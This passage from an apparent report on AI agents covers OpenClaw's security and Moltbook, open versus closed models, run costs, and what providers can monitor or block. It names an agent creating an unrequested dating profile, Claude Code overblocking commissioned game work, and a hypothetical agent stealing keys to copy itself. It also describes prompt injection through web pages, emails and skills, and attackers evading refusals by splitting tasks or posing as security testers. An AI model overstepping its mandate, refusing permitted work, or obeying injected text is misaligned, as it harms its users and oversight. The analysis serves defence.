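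This works because the model receives the request and the web page as text in one prompt. The scaffold can label the page as a tool result, and companies train models to give priority to the user, but neither guarantees that the model will ignore the hidden line. OpenClaw's developers warn that even strong instructions don't solve the problem.

A poem is harmless, but the same method can do serious damage if an agent has private data, reads untrusted text and can act. Without private data, it has no secrets to leak. If it reads only what its owner writes, a stranger can't give it instructions. If it can't act, the worst it can do is write a bad answer. An agent that manages email meets all three conditions, because the inbox is private, anyone can write to it, and the agent can reply.

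Even an agent that can only browse the web may be able to leak data. A web address can contain other text, so an agent that opens an address with a password in it gives the password to whoever runs the site.

The security company Palo Alto Networks describes a similar hypothetical scenario in *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis*. A user asks OpenClaw to research a topic and write a social media post about it. One of the search results contains hidden instructions, and the agent, following them, reads the user's secrets and publishes them in the post. Each step uses an ability that people want the agent to have.

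Restricting who can message the agent helps, but doesn't protect it from instructions hidden in the web pages and emails it reads. Such an instruction could also get into a memory file that the scaffold loads every day. OpenClaw therefore records where its memories came from. It doesn't automatically include files marked as untrusted in the prompt, and "dreaming" does not copy untrusted material into long-term memory.

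### Incidents and restrictions

In January 2026, Cisco's AI security researchers tested a third-party OpenClaw skill. The skill sent data out and used prompt injection without the user's knowledge. This one case doesn't show how common such skills are, but Cisco also found that the skill registry did too little to keep them out.

A malicious skill doesn't need to contain a program, because the model may follow harmful instructions written in plain English. OpenClaw's documentation advises people to treat skills from others as untrusted code and read them first. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub now shows security scan results before installation. The scans should catch known malware more easily than cleverly worded instructions.

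Agents can also cause trouble without an attacker. In February, news outlets reported that Jack Luo, a computer science student, had set up an OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do and join websites for agents. He later found that it had created a profile for him on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site, and was screening possible matches. Luo said he hadn't explicitly told it to do this, and that the profile didn't represent him well. Auto-GPT made the same kind of mistake when O'Dell asked for a restaurant and got a reservation, but Luo's case involved the user's identity.

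The following month, Chinese authorities restricted the use of OpenClaw by government agencies, state-owned companies and banks, partly because they were worried about leaks and deleted data. But several local governments announced support for businesses built around OpenClaw, and the Chinese technology companies Tencent and Z.ai announced services based on it.

OpenClaw 2.0 came out on August 30, 2026. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) describes changes to installation, memory, skills, security and other parts. *The Register*, a technology news site, complained that the new version still didn't turn on its sandbox automatically and stored passwords and API keys unencrypted. In its view, the developers had made a potentially dangerous tool available to more people without making it secure by default.

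With the sandbox off, the agent's tools run directly on the owner's machine. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the sandbox is imperfect but still substantially limits what a misguided model can do to files and programs. That protection is a strong argument for turning the sandbox on by default, especially for beginners, who are the least likely to change the setting. But a sandbox wouldn't have prevented the dating profile, and it can't protect an email account the owner has connected to the agent.

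The main assumption behind OpenClaw is that each gateway has one trusted operator. Its developers advise people who don't trust one another to use separate gateways, passwords and keys. Version 2.0 lets several people share a session, but *The Register* noted that these sessions lack their own barriers around files and network access.

Later releases have added ways to watch the agent and recover from mistakes. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw v2026.9.3* (2026), the September release lets people watch the agent's actions live in a browser. This helps only when someone is watching, and owners usually aren't when the agent works at night. OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) lists full backups among the new features for October.

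### Moltbook

On January 28, 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, an internet forum where only AI agents were supposed to post. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw and checked the site about every half hour. They discussed philosophy, religion and unions, and some proposed languages that humans couldn't read. Elon Musk called Moltbook the very early stages of the singularity, a hypothetical point when technological progress accelerates beyond human control.

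But people could post on Moltbook too. Reece Rogers, a reporter for *Wired*, did so by copying the commands that the site gave to agents. A person could also tell an agent exactly what to write, and *The Verge* linked several prominent accounts to people with something to promote. In February, Moltbook introduced a puzzle that is easier for a language model than for a human to solve in the time allowed. People can still have a model solve the puzzle and then post whatever they like.

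The site's count of 1.5 million agents was also misleading. Researchers at the security company Wiz found that the agents belonged to only 17,000 owners, an average of about 88 each. They also found a key in the site's public code that gave access to private messages and to the credentials agents used to log in. Moltbook fixed the flaw within hours. Schlicht had said that he "didn't write one line of code" and had left the coding to an AI assistant.

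A post about escaping human control is therefore poor evidence that an agent wanted to escape. A person may have written or requested it. Even if nobody did, models are trained on a great deal of science fiction and online discussion, and a forum for AI agents is an obvious cue to write in that style. Willison made this point and called the content "complete slop", but he also saw the site as evidence that agents had become much more powerful in recent months.

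Moltbook showed that many agents could sign up to a website and keep returning to it with little work from their owners. It also showed how willingly people would connect agents with access to private data to a stream of text written by strangers. A post with a hidden instruction in it is the same security risk whether a person or an agent wrote it. Meta bought Moltbook in March.

### The case for OpenClaw

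OpenClaw's supporters value the access that worries its critics. For example, the agent has to read a calendar to notice that two appointments clash. Freelancers and small businesses use OpenClaw to research potential customers, check their websites and update sales records, which involves several programs that don't otherwise work together. Journal du Net's *OpenClaw* (2026) calls ease of use the agent's real strength, because once properly installed, it can configure the rest of its environment by itself.

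OpenClaw also gives its owner an unusual amount of control. Foroudian's *OpenClaw open-source AI agent platform* presents it as an alternative to depending on centralized AI tools, since people can run it on their own machines and decide which data and tools it uses. They can read its memory, change its code, and switch to another model without losing their notes. If the model is hosted, though, its provider still receives any private text in the prompts.

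The owner also becomes responsible for security. OpenClaw provides a command that checks an installation for unsafe settings, ready-made configurations with tighter restrictions, and lists of who may contact the agent. These help an owner who understands them, but one of the project's maintainers warned that for anyone who can't use a command line, OpenClaw is "far too dangerous of a project for you to use safely". The newsletter *Platformer* praised OpenClaw's flexibility and open license but found it too complex and risky for casual users.

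## Do these agents run on hosted APIs or on open models?

In 2023, nearly every self-prompting agent that worked at all ran on a hosted model, usually one of OpenAI's. As of late 2026, people run agents on both closed models, whose makers keep the weights private, and open-weight models. Closed models still do best on agent tasks, and most estimates put open-weight models four to ten months behind. Agents that use open-weight models often run on a hosted API too, because the strongest of these models need far more memory than a home computer has.

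### Open models as agents in 2023

Auto-GPT normally needed a paid OpenAI account. BabyAGI called OpenAI's models by default, but its users could switch to Meta's Llama running on a home computer. This avoided OpenAI's fees, but the open models of the time made poor agents. Vicuna, for example, scored zero in Yang and colleagues' tests of Auto-GPT.

*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest comparison from that year. It tested eight hosted models and 19 open ones in eight settings, including a Linux command line, a database, a card game, the household game ALFWorld and the simulated shop WebShop. On each turn the model wrote a thought and an action. The scaffold dropped the oldest messages once the history passed about 3,500 tokens, so the agents had roughly as little context as Auto-GPT did.

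Some settings were much easier than others. To stop the easy ones from dominating the result, Liu and colleagues divided each of a model's scores *s*ᵢ by the average *m*ᵢ of all 27 models in that setting:

overall score = (*s*₁/*m*₁ + *s*₂/*m*₂ + … + *s*₈/*m*₈) / 8

An average model therefore scores 1. GPT-4 scored 4.01, Claude 2 scored 2.49 and GPT-3.5 scored 2.32. The best open model, Code Llama with 34 billion parameters, scored 0.96, below the weakest hosted model's 1.25. The hosted models averaged 2.15 and the open ones 0.51.

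The size of the gap depended on the task:

| Setting | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Best open model in that setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household game | 78.0 | 16.0 | 12.0 |
| Command line | 42.4 | 32.6 | 15.3 |
| Database | 32.0 | 36.7 | 14.7 |
| Online shopping (with partial credit) | 61.1 | 64.1 | 52.1 |

GPT-4 scored 78% on the household game, compared with 48.5% when it ran inside Auto-GPT. The gap is consistent with the GAIA team's suspicion that Auto-GPT's scaffold makes GPT-4 perform worse, but it doesn't prove it, because the two tests used different numbers of games and different prompts.

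Many failures had little to do with planning. Across all 27 models, 64% of the household runs ended because the model chose an action that wasn't on the list. In the database tasks, 53% ended because the reply had the wrong format, and the model got no second try. A scaffold that tolerated such errors or allowed retries would have saved some of these runs.

The open models were also fairly small. Liu and colleagues didn't have the computing power to test any with more than 70 billion parameters. But size wasn't the whole problem, since Llama 2 scored 0.78 with 70 billion parameters and 0.77 with 13 billion. Vicuna's 13-billion version, built on the same base model as the 13-billion Llama 2, scored 0.93 after training on people's conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The 7-billion version of Llama 2, the easiest to run at home, scored only 0.34.

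### Three ways to run the model

"Hosted or open" is a misleading choice today, because many companies host open-weight models. There are three common arrangements:

| Arrangement | Example | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model on its maker's API | Claude Fable 5.2 | An account |
| Open-weight model on a rented server | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | An account |
| Open-weight model on one's own machine | Qwen3.8 27B | A computer with enough memory |

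The first two differ in who may run the server. Anthropic also sells Fable 5.2 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but it chooses the sellers. Anyone with the hardware can offer an open-weight model, within the limits of its license. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3*, a profile of a large Chinese model, lists 11 companies that sell access to the model and notes that its license restricts commercial use.

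Open weights don't guarantee a choice of supplier. Artificial Analysis's *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, a November 2026 comparison of open-weight models, lists 27 suppliers for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 29 for GLM-5.3, but only Tencent for its own Hy4.

Switching to an open-weight model can be as simple as changing an address in the scaffold's settings. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists one address for requests in OpenAI's format and another for requests in Anthropic's, so a scaffold written for either company's models can call DeepSeek's instead.

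### The gap in early 2026

*AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested five closed models and four open-weight ones on much longer tasks than those of 2023. The benchmark has 138 tasks grouped into 32 scenarios. In one scenario, the agent builds the board game Gomoku in five stages, each adding features to the last. A scenario takes about 90 tool calls and a million tokens on average.

An agent's score is the share of a task's criteria that its work meets. If it meets fewer than 60%, another model, acting as the user, lists the criteria it missed and the agent tries again. The closed models averaged 48.4% and the open-weight ones 32.1%. As in 2023, every closed model beat every open one. The weakest closed model, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 44.3%, and the best open one, GLM-4.6 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 38.6%.

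The gap was far from uniform:

| Kind of task | GPT-5.2 (closed) | GLM-4.6 (open) |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 52.2% | 59.2% |
| Websites, the part users see | 74.7% | 64.3% |
| Software that runs on the server | 61.0% | 20.0% |
| Research | 64.4% | 32.0% |

Two closed models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did much of the grading, which might have biased the scores toward closed models or toward the Claude and Gemini families. But human experts who graded 50 of the tasks agreed closely with the models' grades, and an OpenAI model scored highest.

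### The gap in late 2026

All of those models are now out of date. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, combines nine tests into its Intelligence Index. Several are agent tasks, such as working at a command line, operating business software and changing the code of open-source projects. Others test knowledge, physics and reading professional documents.

| Model | Maker | Weights | Index |
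|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Closed | 65 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Closed | 57 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | Open | 46 |
| Hy4 | Tencent | Open | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | Open | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Open | 32 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | Open | 31 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | Open | 26 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba | Open | 20 |

The open-weight scores come from the November comparison, and GPT-6 Astra's score comes from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. Artificial Analysis also published Fable 5.2's score in November. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra that month.

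Kimi, the best open-weight model, is 19 points behind the best closed model and 11 points ahead of the next open-weight one. For anyone who can't use Kimi, perhaps because of its license or price, the gap between open and closed models is about 30 points.

In April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) reported a gap of only 6 points between the leading open and closed models. It used an earlier version of the index with different tests, so the two figures don't show that the gap has tripled.

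The gap can be very small on an older public test, SWE-bench Verified. The Chinese open-weight model MiniMax M2.5 solved 80.2% of its problems, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to the technology news site Dataconomy. The gap is wider on harder problems, as in Liu and Han's tests.

### The lag in months

Epoch AI measures the gap by how long ago the best closed model was as good as the best open one is now, using an index that combines many benchmarks. In October 2025, it found an average lag of about three months. In May 2026, it put the lag since January at four months, or 8 points on the index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

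The lag is longer in some areas. Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models* gives figures from autumn 2026 of six to seven months for cybersecurity and about seven months for a test of visual reasoning about assembling IKEA furniture.

*How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that open models lag closed ones by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. One plausible reason for the difference is that developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, but not to problems they have never seen.

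The measured lag also depends on the method. The post measures the time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open model first matching it. Suppose a closed model first scores 60% on some test in January, and no open model does so until November. The method then records a ten-month lag in November, even if the new open model also beats closed models released in June. Kimi K2.5 produced a ten-month lag in this way, though according to the post, the model was not that far behind.

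A lag of a few months can make a large difference for agents, because METR found that their time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If open-weight models follow the same path four months later, the best closed models' horizon at any moment is 2^(4/3.6) ≈ 2.2 times as long as theirs. With a seven-month lag, it is about 3.9 times as long. When the closed models reach 27 hours, the open ones would be at roughly 12 or 7 hours, respectively.

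Many agent jobs don't require a model that can handle the longest tasks. An assistant that schedules a reminder needs a few correct tool calls, and a model some months behind the best can make those. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly. By contrast, they thought nobody had used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, despite the enormous attention it got in January 2025.

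### What people actually use

Nobody publishes a full count of which models agents call. The best public data come from OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models through a single API.

On OpenRouter, open-weight models produced 69.1% of the tokens that could be classed as coming from open or closed models in June 2026, according to the investor Tunguz. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) found in April that the share of tokens from Chinese companies with open-weight models had grown from almost nothing to more than half within a year, while the total number of tokens it tracked had grown 11-fold.

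Dataconomy reports that agents generate more than half of all output tokens on OpenRouter, and that programming grew from 11% of token use to over 50% during 2025. OpenRouter's chief operating officer, Chris Clark, said Chinese open-weight models were "disproportionately heavy in agentic flows run by U.S. firms." OpenClaw topped OpenRouter's list of applications in February 2026 with 140 billion tokens, ahead of the coding agent Kilo Code with 90.9 billion. The list includes only applications that agree to tracking.

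These shares are weak evidence about the whole market. TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026) estimates that OpenRouter carries 1–2% of the world's language model tokens, and notes that its users lean towards open models. Someone who wants only Claude can buy it from Anthropic, and most people who use Claude Code or Codex have no reason to go through a router. People who run a model on their own machine don't appear in the data either.

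Tokens are also a poor measure of spending. Codesota notes that tokens from premium companies cost 10 to 30 times as much as others. If closed tokens cost *r* times as much as open ones on average, the open models' share of the money is

0.691 / (0.691 + 0.309*r*)

which is 18% for *r* = 10 and 7% for *r* = 30. On these assumptions, OpenRouter's customers buy most of their tokens from open models and spend most of their money on closed ones.

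A sensible developer might give routine steps to a cheap model and difficult ones to an expensive one. Some people have also moved their main work to open-weight models. TBPN Digest reports that David Heinemeier Hansson, founder of the software company 37signals, made Kimi K2 his everyday model.

### The hardware for running a model at home

The scaffold can run on an old desktop, but running the model is much harder because all of its weights have to fit in fast memory.

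The memory a model's weights need, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the number of bits used to store each one, divided by 8. Developers often release weights with 16 bits per parameter, and users can round them to 4 bits, which loses some accuracy. At 4 bits, each billion parameters takes half a gigabyte.

| Model | Parameters | Active for each token | Weights at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
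| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1,400 GB |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 40 billion | 377 GB |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 276 GB |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 14 GB |

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI processor, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so running Kimi K3.1 Pro takes at least 18 H100s and running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash takes at least four. The best gaming graphics cards have 24 or 32 gigabytes, which is enough to run Qwen3.8 27B.

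In practice, models need more memory than the formula gives. Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model with a trillion parameters, takes about 594 gigabytes in its 4-bit release according to Artificial Analysis (2025), while the formula gives 500. This is probably because its developers kept parts of the model at higher precision. The computer also needs memory for the text the model is working on, and agents have long records.

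The large models in the table use only a small part of their weights for each token. This design, called a mixture of experts, makes them faster and cheaper to run. It doesn't reduce the memory they need, because the next token may use a different part.

An agent running on a home computer therefore has to use a much smaller model. Qwen3.8 27B scores 20 on the Intelligence Index, less than half of Kimi K3.1 Pro's 46. In Liu and Han's tests, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which could also run on a good home computer, solved fewer than half as many hard problems as Claude Opus 5.5.

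Small models improve quickly, though. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. If that gap still holds, a home computer in late 2026 can run something about as capable as the best hosted models of late 2025, at least on benchmarks. Those hosted models were far better agents than GPT-4 was in spring 2023.

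### What a run costs

At GPT-4's prices in the spring of 2023, a step with 4,000 tokens of prompt and 500 of reply cost

4 × $0.03 + 0.5 × $0.06 = $0.15

so a run of 50 steps cost $7.50. It used 200,000 input tokens and 25,000 output tokens.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives that model's prices as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The same run now costs

0.2 × $8 + 0.025 × $40 = $2.60

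or about a third as much. The saving is a little smaller than it looks, because recent Claude models split the same text into about a third more tokens than older ones. Adjusting for this brings the cost to about $3.50.

An open-weight model can be far cheaper. According to Yotta Labs (2026), a computing company, DeepSeek charges $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens for V4.1 Flash off-peak, and double at peak. At those prices, the run costs 4.5 cents off-peak and 9 cents at peak. With Kimi K3, which costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the run costs about 98 cents. Moonshot AI has since released K3.1 Pro, which is about a third cheaper than K3 by Artificial Analysis's average price.

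### Sending the whole record

These sums assume that every prompt has 4,000 tokens. Auto-GPT kept its prompts short by dropping old messages, but a modern agent usually sends its whole record each time. Suppose the first prompt has 4,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000, made up of the model's reply and the result of its action. The 50th prompt is then 102,000 tokens long, and by the formula for a growing record the scaffold sends

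50 × 4,000 + 2,000 × (50 × 49)/2 = 2,650,000 tokens

in all, 13 times as many as before. At full price, Fable 5.2 would charge $21.20 for this input and $1.00 for the output.

Caching removes most of that cost, because the provider stores its calculations for the part of the prompt that repeats. In this run, 2,548,000 tokens are repeats and only 102,000 are new.

Anthropic charges $0.20 per million for repeated tokens with Fable 5.2. That is a fortieth of the normal input price, a much bigger discount than the tenth it has usually charged. Leaving aside any fee for storing the text, the run costs

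0.102 × $8 + 2.548 × $0.20 + 0.025 × $40 ≈ $2.33

The 100-call example whose input cost $41 at full price would come to about $1.80 at this rate, instead of $5.

| Model | 50 short prompts | Whole record, no caching | Whole record, with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, spring 2023 | $7.50 | Too long for the model | |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $2.60 | $22.20 | $2.33 |
| Kimi K3 | $0.98 | $8.33 | $1.45 |
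| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $0.05 | $0.41 | $0.04 |

The figure for Kimi K3 with caching uses a price of $0.30 per million repeated tokens, which follows from Artificial Analysis's average price. The price for repeated tokens on DeepSeek is $0.003 per million.

With caching, keeping an agent's full history in the prompt now costs about as much as sending short prompts without caching, so agents can avoid forgetting earlier steps as they did in 2023.

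Long runs are still expensive with caching, because the number of repeated tokens grows with the square of the number of calls. With 400 calls instead of 50, the last prompt has 802,000 tokens and the scaffold sends about 161 million in total. The bill for Fable 5.2 is then about $46, which is twenty times as much for eight times as many calls, and repeated tokens make up more than two thirds of it.

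Pauses can raise the bill too. Providers eventually delete the stored calculations, so if an agent runs every half hour, as OpenClaw does by default, its user may pay full price to process its record each time.

### Price per token and price per task

A model with a lower price per token can still cost more to use, because models differ in how many tokens they generate. Reasoning models can generate thousands of reasoning tokens before a single tool call, and the user pays for these as output.

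Artificial Analysis therefore also measures the average cost of completing a task from its index. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) published these figures:

| Model | Weights | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $1.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $0.94 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | $0.04 |

Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight model at the time, was hardly cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol. The large savings came from weaker models.

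Higher token use can also offset a price cut. Anthropic lowered the price of repeated input by 75% for Claude Fable 5.1, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the model cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, presumably because it used more tokens. It also scored higher, so some users may have found the extra cost worthwhile.

Running a model at home replaces the price per token with the cost of a computer and its electricity. Ignoring electricity, a $3,000 computer would pay for itself after about 1,300 runs if each replaced a cached 50-step run on Fable 5.2, or about 79,000 if each replaced a run on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Both comparisons favor the home computer, because they don't account for the model it can run being weaker than either.

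Renting a small model can cost more than renting a large one. Artificial Analysis gives an average price of $0.47 per million tokens for Qwen3.8 27B and $0.18 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which has 20 times as many parameters and scores 13 points higher. DeepSeek's model uses only 16 billion of its parameters for each token, while Qwen's uses all 27 billion, which probably explains part of the price difference. For most people, then, saving money is a weak reason to run an agent's model at home, and keeping private text on their own machine is a better one.

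### How fast costs are falling

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. In its example, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents. That is a 750-fold drop, compared with about 47-fold over 18 months at the average rate.

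The estimate is for the price of a fixed level of ability, which falls so quickly partly because open-weight models are cheap. The price of the best available model has fallen much less. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens in the spring of 2023, compared with $8 and $40 for Claude Fable 5.2. Running an agent on the strongest model still costs dollars, but using an open-weight model that is a few months behind can reduce that to cents.

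## What can a model provider stop, and what changes when the model is open?

The provider of a hosted model can refuse an agent's requests, slow them down, or close the account that sends them. But it has to notice misuse first, and it sees only the text that passes through its own servers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it has no such control over copies that run elsewhere. Hosting companies, websites and payment services can still hinder an agent.

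### What the provider sees and does

An agent sends much of its record with every call, so the provider can often see the goal, the plan and the results of earlier actions. The provider may not see the user's reasons or what happens afterwards.

| Action | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring traffic | Openly harmful plans, patterns across many calls | A purpose that no prompt mentions |
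| Refusing a request | Clearly harmful steps | The same step with an innocent explanation |
| Limiting the rate | Agents that make a great many calls | Harm that takes only a few calls |
| Banning an account | Everything that runs through the account | New accounts and stolen keys |
| Changing prices or terms | Uses that cost too much or break the rules | People who will pay, or who ignore rules |
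| Withdrawing a model | All use of it through that provider | People who switch to another model |

Staff could not read all this traffic. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are programs that check prompts and replies for signs of harm, and tools that summarize large numbers of conversations, according to its report *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025).

Even a good classifier raises many false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a criminal, and a classifier flags 90% of the criminals and 1% of everyone else. Among a million accounts, it flags 90 criminals and 9,999 innocent people, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. The provider can have people investigate the flagged accounts, which takes time, or block them automatically, which stops a lot of legitimate work.

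Software developers complained of such overblocking in autumn 2026, saying that Claude Code was blocking game work that clients had commissioned (Ana Maria Constantin, *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games*, 2026). A provider can't easily tell from a prompt who owns the rights to a game.

Rate limits are less targeted. Anthropic limits how much its subscribers can use Claude in each five-hour session and each week, but those who turn on pay-as-you-go credits can continue. These limits do more to protect the company's capacity than to stop a harmful agent, which may need only a few calls to empty an inbox.

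A provider can withdraw access to its models even from people whose agent is open source. FOSS Force (2026) reports that Google ended service for non-paying users of Gemini CLI, its open-source coding agent, but kept it for paying users. Anyone could still copy the code, but it no longer came with free access to Google's models.

### How late the bans came

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity that it later attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group had built a scaffold around Claude Code and used it to target roughly thirty organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Claude did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

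The attackers got past Claude's refusals by splitting the work into small tasks that each looked harmless. They also told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security company and was testing defenses. The model had no way to check this, and a real security tester might send nearly the same prompts.

Anthropic banned the accounts over the next ten days as it identified them, and told the affected organizations. By then the attackers had broken into a few of those organizations. Anthropic published the case on November 13, about two months after detecting it. Its announcement gives no start date for the campaign, so it is unclear how long the attackers were active before they were detected.

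Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Several of the attackers used stolen API keys, which let them run agents at someone else's expense and under that person's name. One French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys. The activist's software switched between keys so that its requests blended in with the key owners' requests. The attacks breached at least 14 of 42 targets.

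Disabling a stolen key also cuts off the customer who owns it, and it may not stop the thief, who may have others. Another group automatically switched to a victim's keys whenever it found them, and attacked about thirty AI companies in four days.

Users sometimes responded to refusals by just rewording their requests. A Russian-speaking operator used Claude to produce propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. Claude refused to name real people as militants, so the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources. When Claude objected to political criteria in a system for scoring the station's staff, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and kept using them.

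Anthropic found this operation through a tip from outside investigators. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company also gets leads from its own detection tools, partner organizations and public sources. Outside help matters because a provider can no longer see what happens to propaganda once someone publishes it.

The provider may also see a campaign earlier than a social network can, while people are still preparing it. Anthropic says it stopped a French advertising agency's network of about 70 fake news sites before the sites had built a real audience. But the agency had registered the sites in mid-2025, at least several months before the ban, and had already published at least 8,913 articles.

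Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, according to *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. We don't know what share of the misuse Anthropic caught, because nobody can count the accounts it missed.

Withholding a model seems to have worked better. The group that attacked the AI companies tried more than a dozen approaches to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

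### The fight over subscriptions

The 2026 disputes over OpenClaw were more about money and capacity than safety. An API customer pays for every token, while a subscriber pays a flat monthly price and gets a usage allowance meant for a person typing. Many people connected OpenClaw to a subscription, and their agents ran day and night.

Google acted first, suspending accounts that had used OpenClaw through a login for Antigravity, its coding tool. *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, a post on Google's developer forum, reproduces the reply one customer received after waiting three weeks. Support cited a "zero tolerance policy" and refused to restore the account. On February 27, however, Google announced that it was restoring access for everyone it had restricted for using outside tools, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Another forum post, *Gemini Disabled on Antigravity IDE, How to Restore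 Access?*, confirms an automated unban of all affected accounts. Google kept the rule and recommended an API key to anyone who wanted to use an outside agent.

That winter, Anthropic's documentation ruled out using a subscription login in any other product. After an outcry, the company said that nothing was changing, according to Engineer's Codex. Late on Friday, April 3, it announced that subscriptions would no longer cover outside agents such as OpenClaw, starting the next day. People could still call Claude from OpenClaw, but had to pay by usage.

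In an email to customers quoted in TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026), Anthropic blamed the "outsized strain" that these tools put on its systems. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026), some subscribers paid $20 to $200 a month and used hundreds or thousands of dollars' worth of tokens. Outside agents also made poor use of caching, so Anthropic had to process the same text repeatedly.

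The sums are plausible, since OpenClaw heartbeats with a full history can cost about $38 a day at API prices, or $1,150 a month.

OpenClaw's developers accused Anthropic of locking out open source. Anthropic had a commercial reason to favor its own agent. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, as saying the company was "prioritizing our customers using our products and API". The change also addressed a real cost problem.

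In May, Anthropic announced a compromise that would give each subscriber a separate monthly credit for agents from June 15, worth $20 to $200 at API prices. The developer Theo Browne calculated that this would cut some people's usage 25-fold. Anthropic paused the change on June 15. According to its help page, *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*, outside apps still draw on the ordinary subscription limits. In October the company added monthly API credits to some plans without changing this.

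Anthropic's written rule hardly changed during this time. In both the April and August versions of its help page on logging in, API keys are the preferred method for outside tools, and the company may allow subscriptions "at its discretion". Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* also forbids developers from routing requests through their users' subscriptions, and the company reserves the right to enforce this without notice.

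OpenClaw can now get around this problem by starting the owner's copy of Claude Code, which handles the login itself. OpenClaw's documentation page *Anthropic* warns that Anthropic could change the billing at any time, and lists subscriptions from OpenAI and three Chinese companies as alternatives. Docker, which makes tools for software developers, also lets people run its agent on a ChatGPT subscription.

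Anthropic could change the terms for OpenClaw's users overnight because most of them had accounts in their own names and wanted to keep them. That reason to comply did not apply to the activist with the stolen keys.

### What anyone can still block when the weights are public

A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in an open-weight model can publish a better version and take down the old download, but it can't delete the copies people already have. Those people can also retrain their copies to refuse less, and the developer doesn't see the prompts or the replies.

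Most people reach the largest open-weight models through a hosting company, which can monitor traffic, refuse requests and ban accounts much as Anthropic can. But 29 companies offer GLM-5.3. If each had a 90% chance of turning away a particular customer, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would accept the customer is 1 − 0.9²⁹, or about 95%. A customer could also rent a bare server and run the model on it, and the server's owner wouldn't normally see the prompts.

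The services an agent uses can also limit what it does. A website can require a login or block a visitor that clicks too fast, a bank can decline a payment, and an email company can close an account that sends spam. These defenses work the same way whichever model the agent uses, and they apply where the harm would occur.

Simple blocks are far from reliable. The group that attacked the AI companies used bots to open accounts on marketplaces and financial exchanges. According to Anthropic, the bots paid commercial services to solve the puzzles meant to keep them out, read the confirmation emails, and passed identity checks automatically. Simple blocks may therefore stop more honest agents than criminal ones.

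### An agent that nobody else can switch off

Some people who discussed Auto-GPT in 2023 took comfort in its dependence on OpenAI. They reasoned that even if a later version broke into a computing center or stole API keys to start more copies of itself, OpenAI could stop it by refusing its requests, unless the agent had broken into OpenAI too. OpenAI could have stopped ChaosGPT the same way. With an open model, no such company would be able to refuse the agent's requests.

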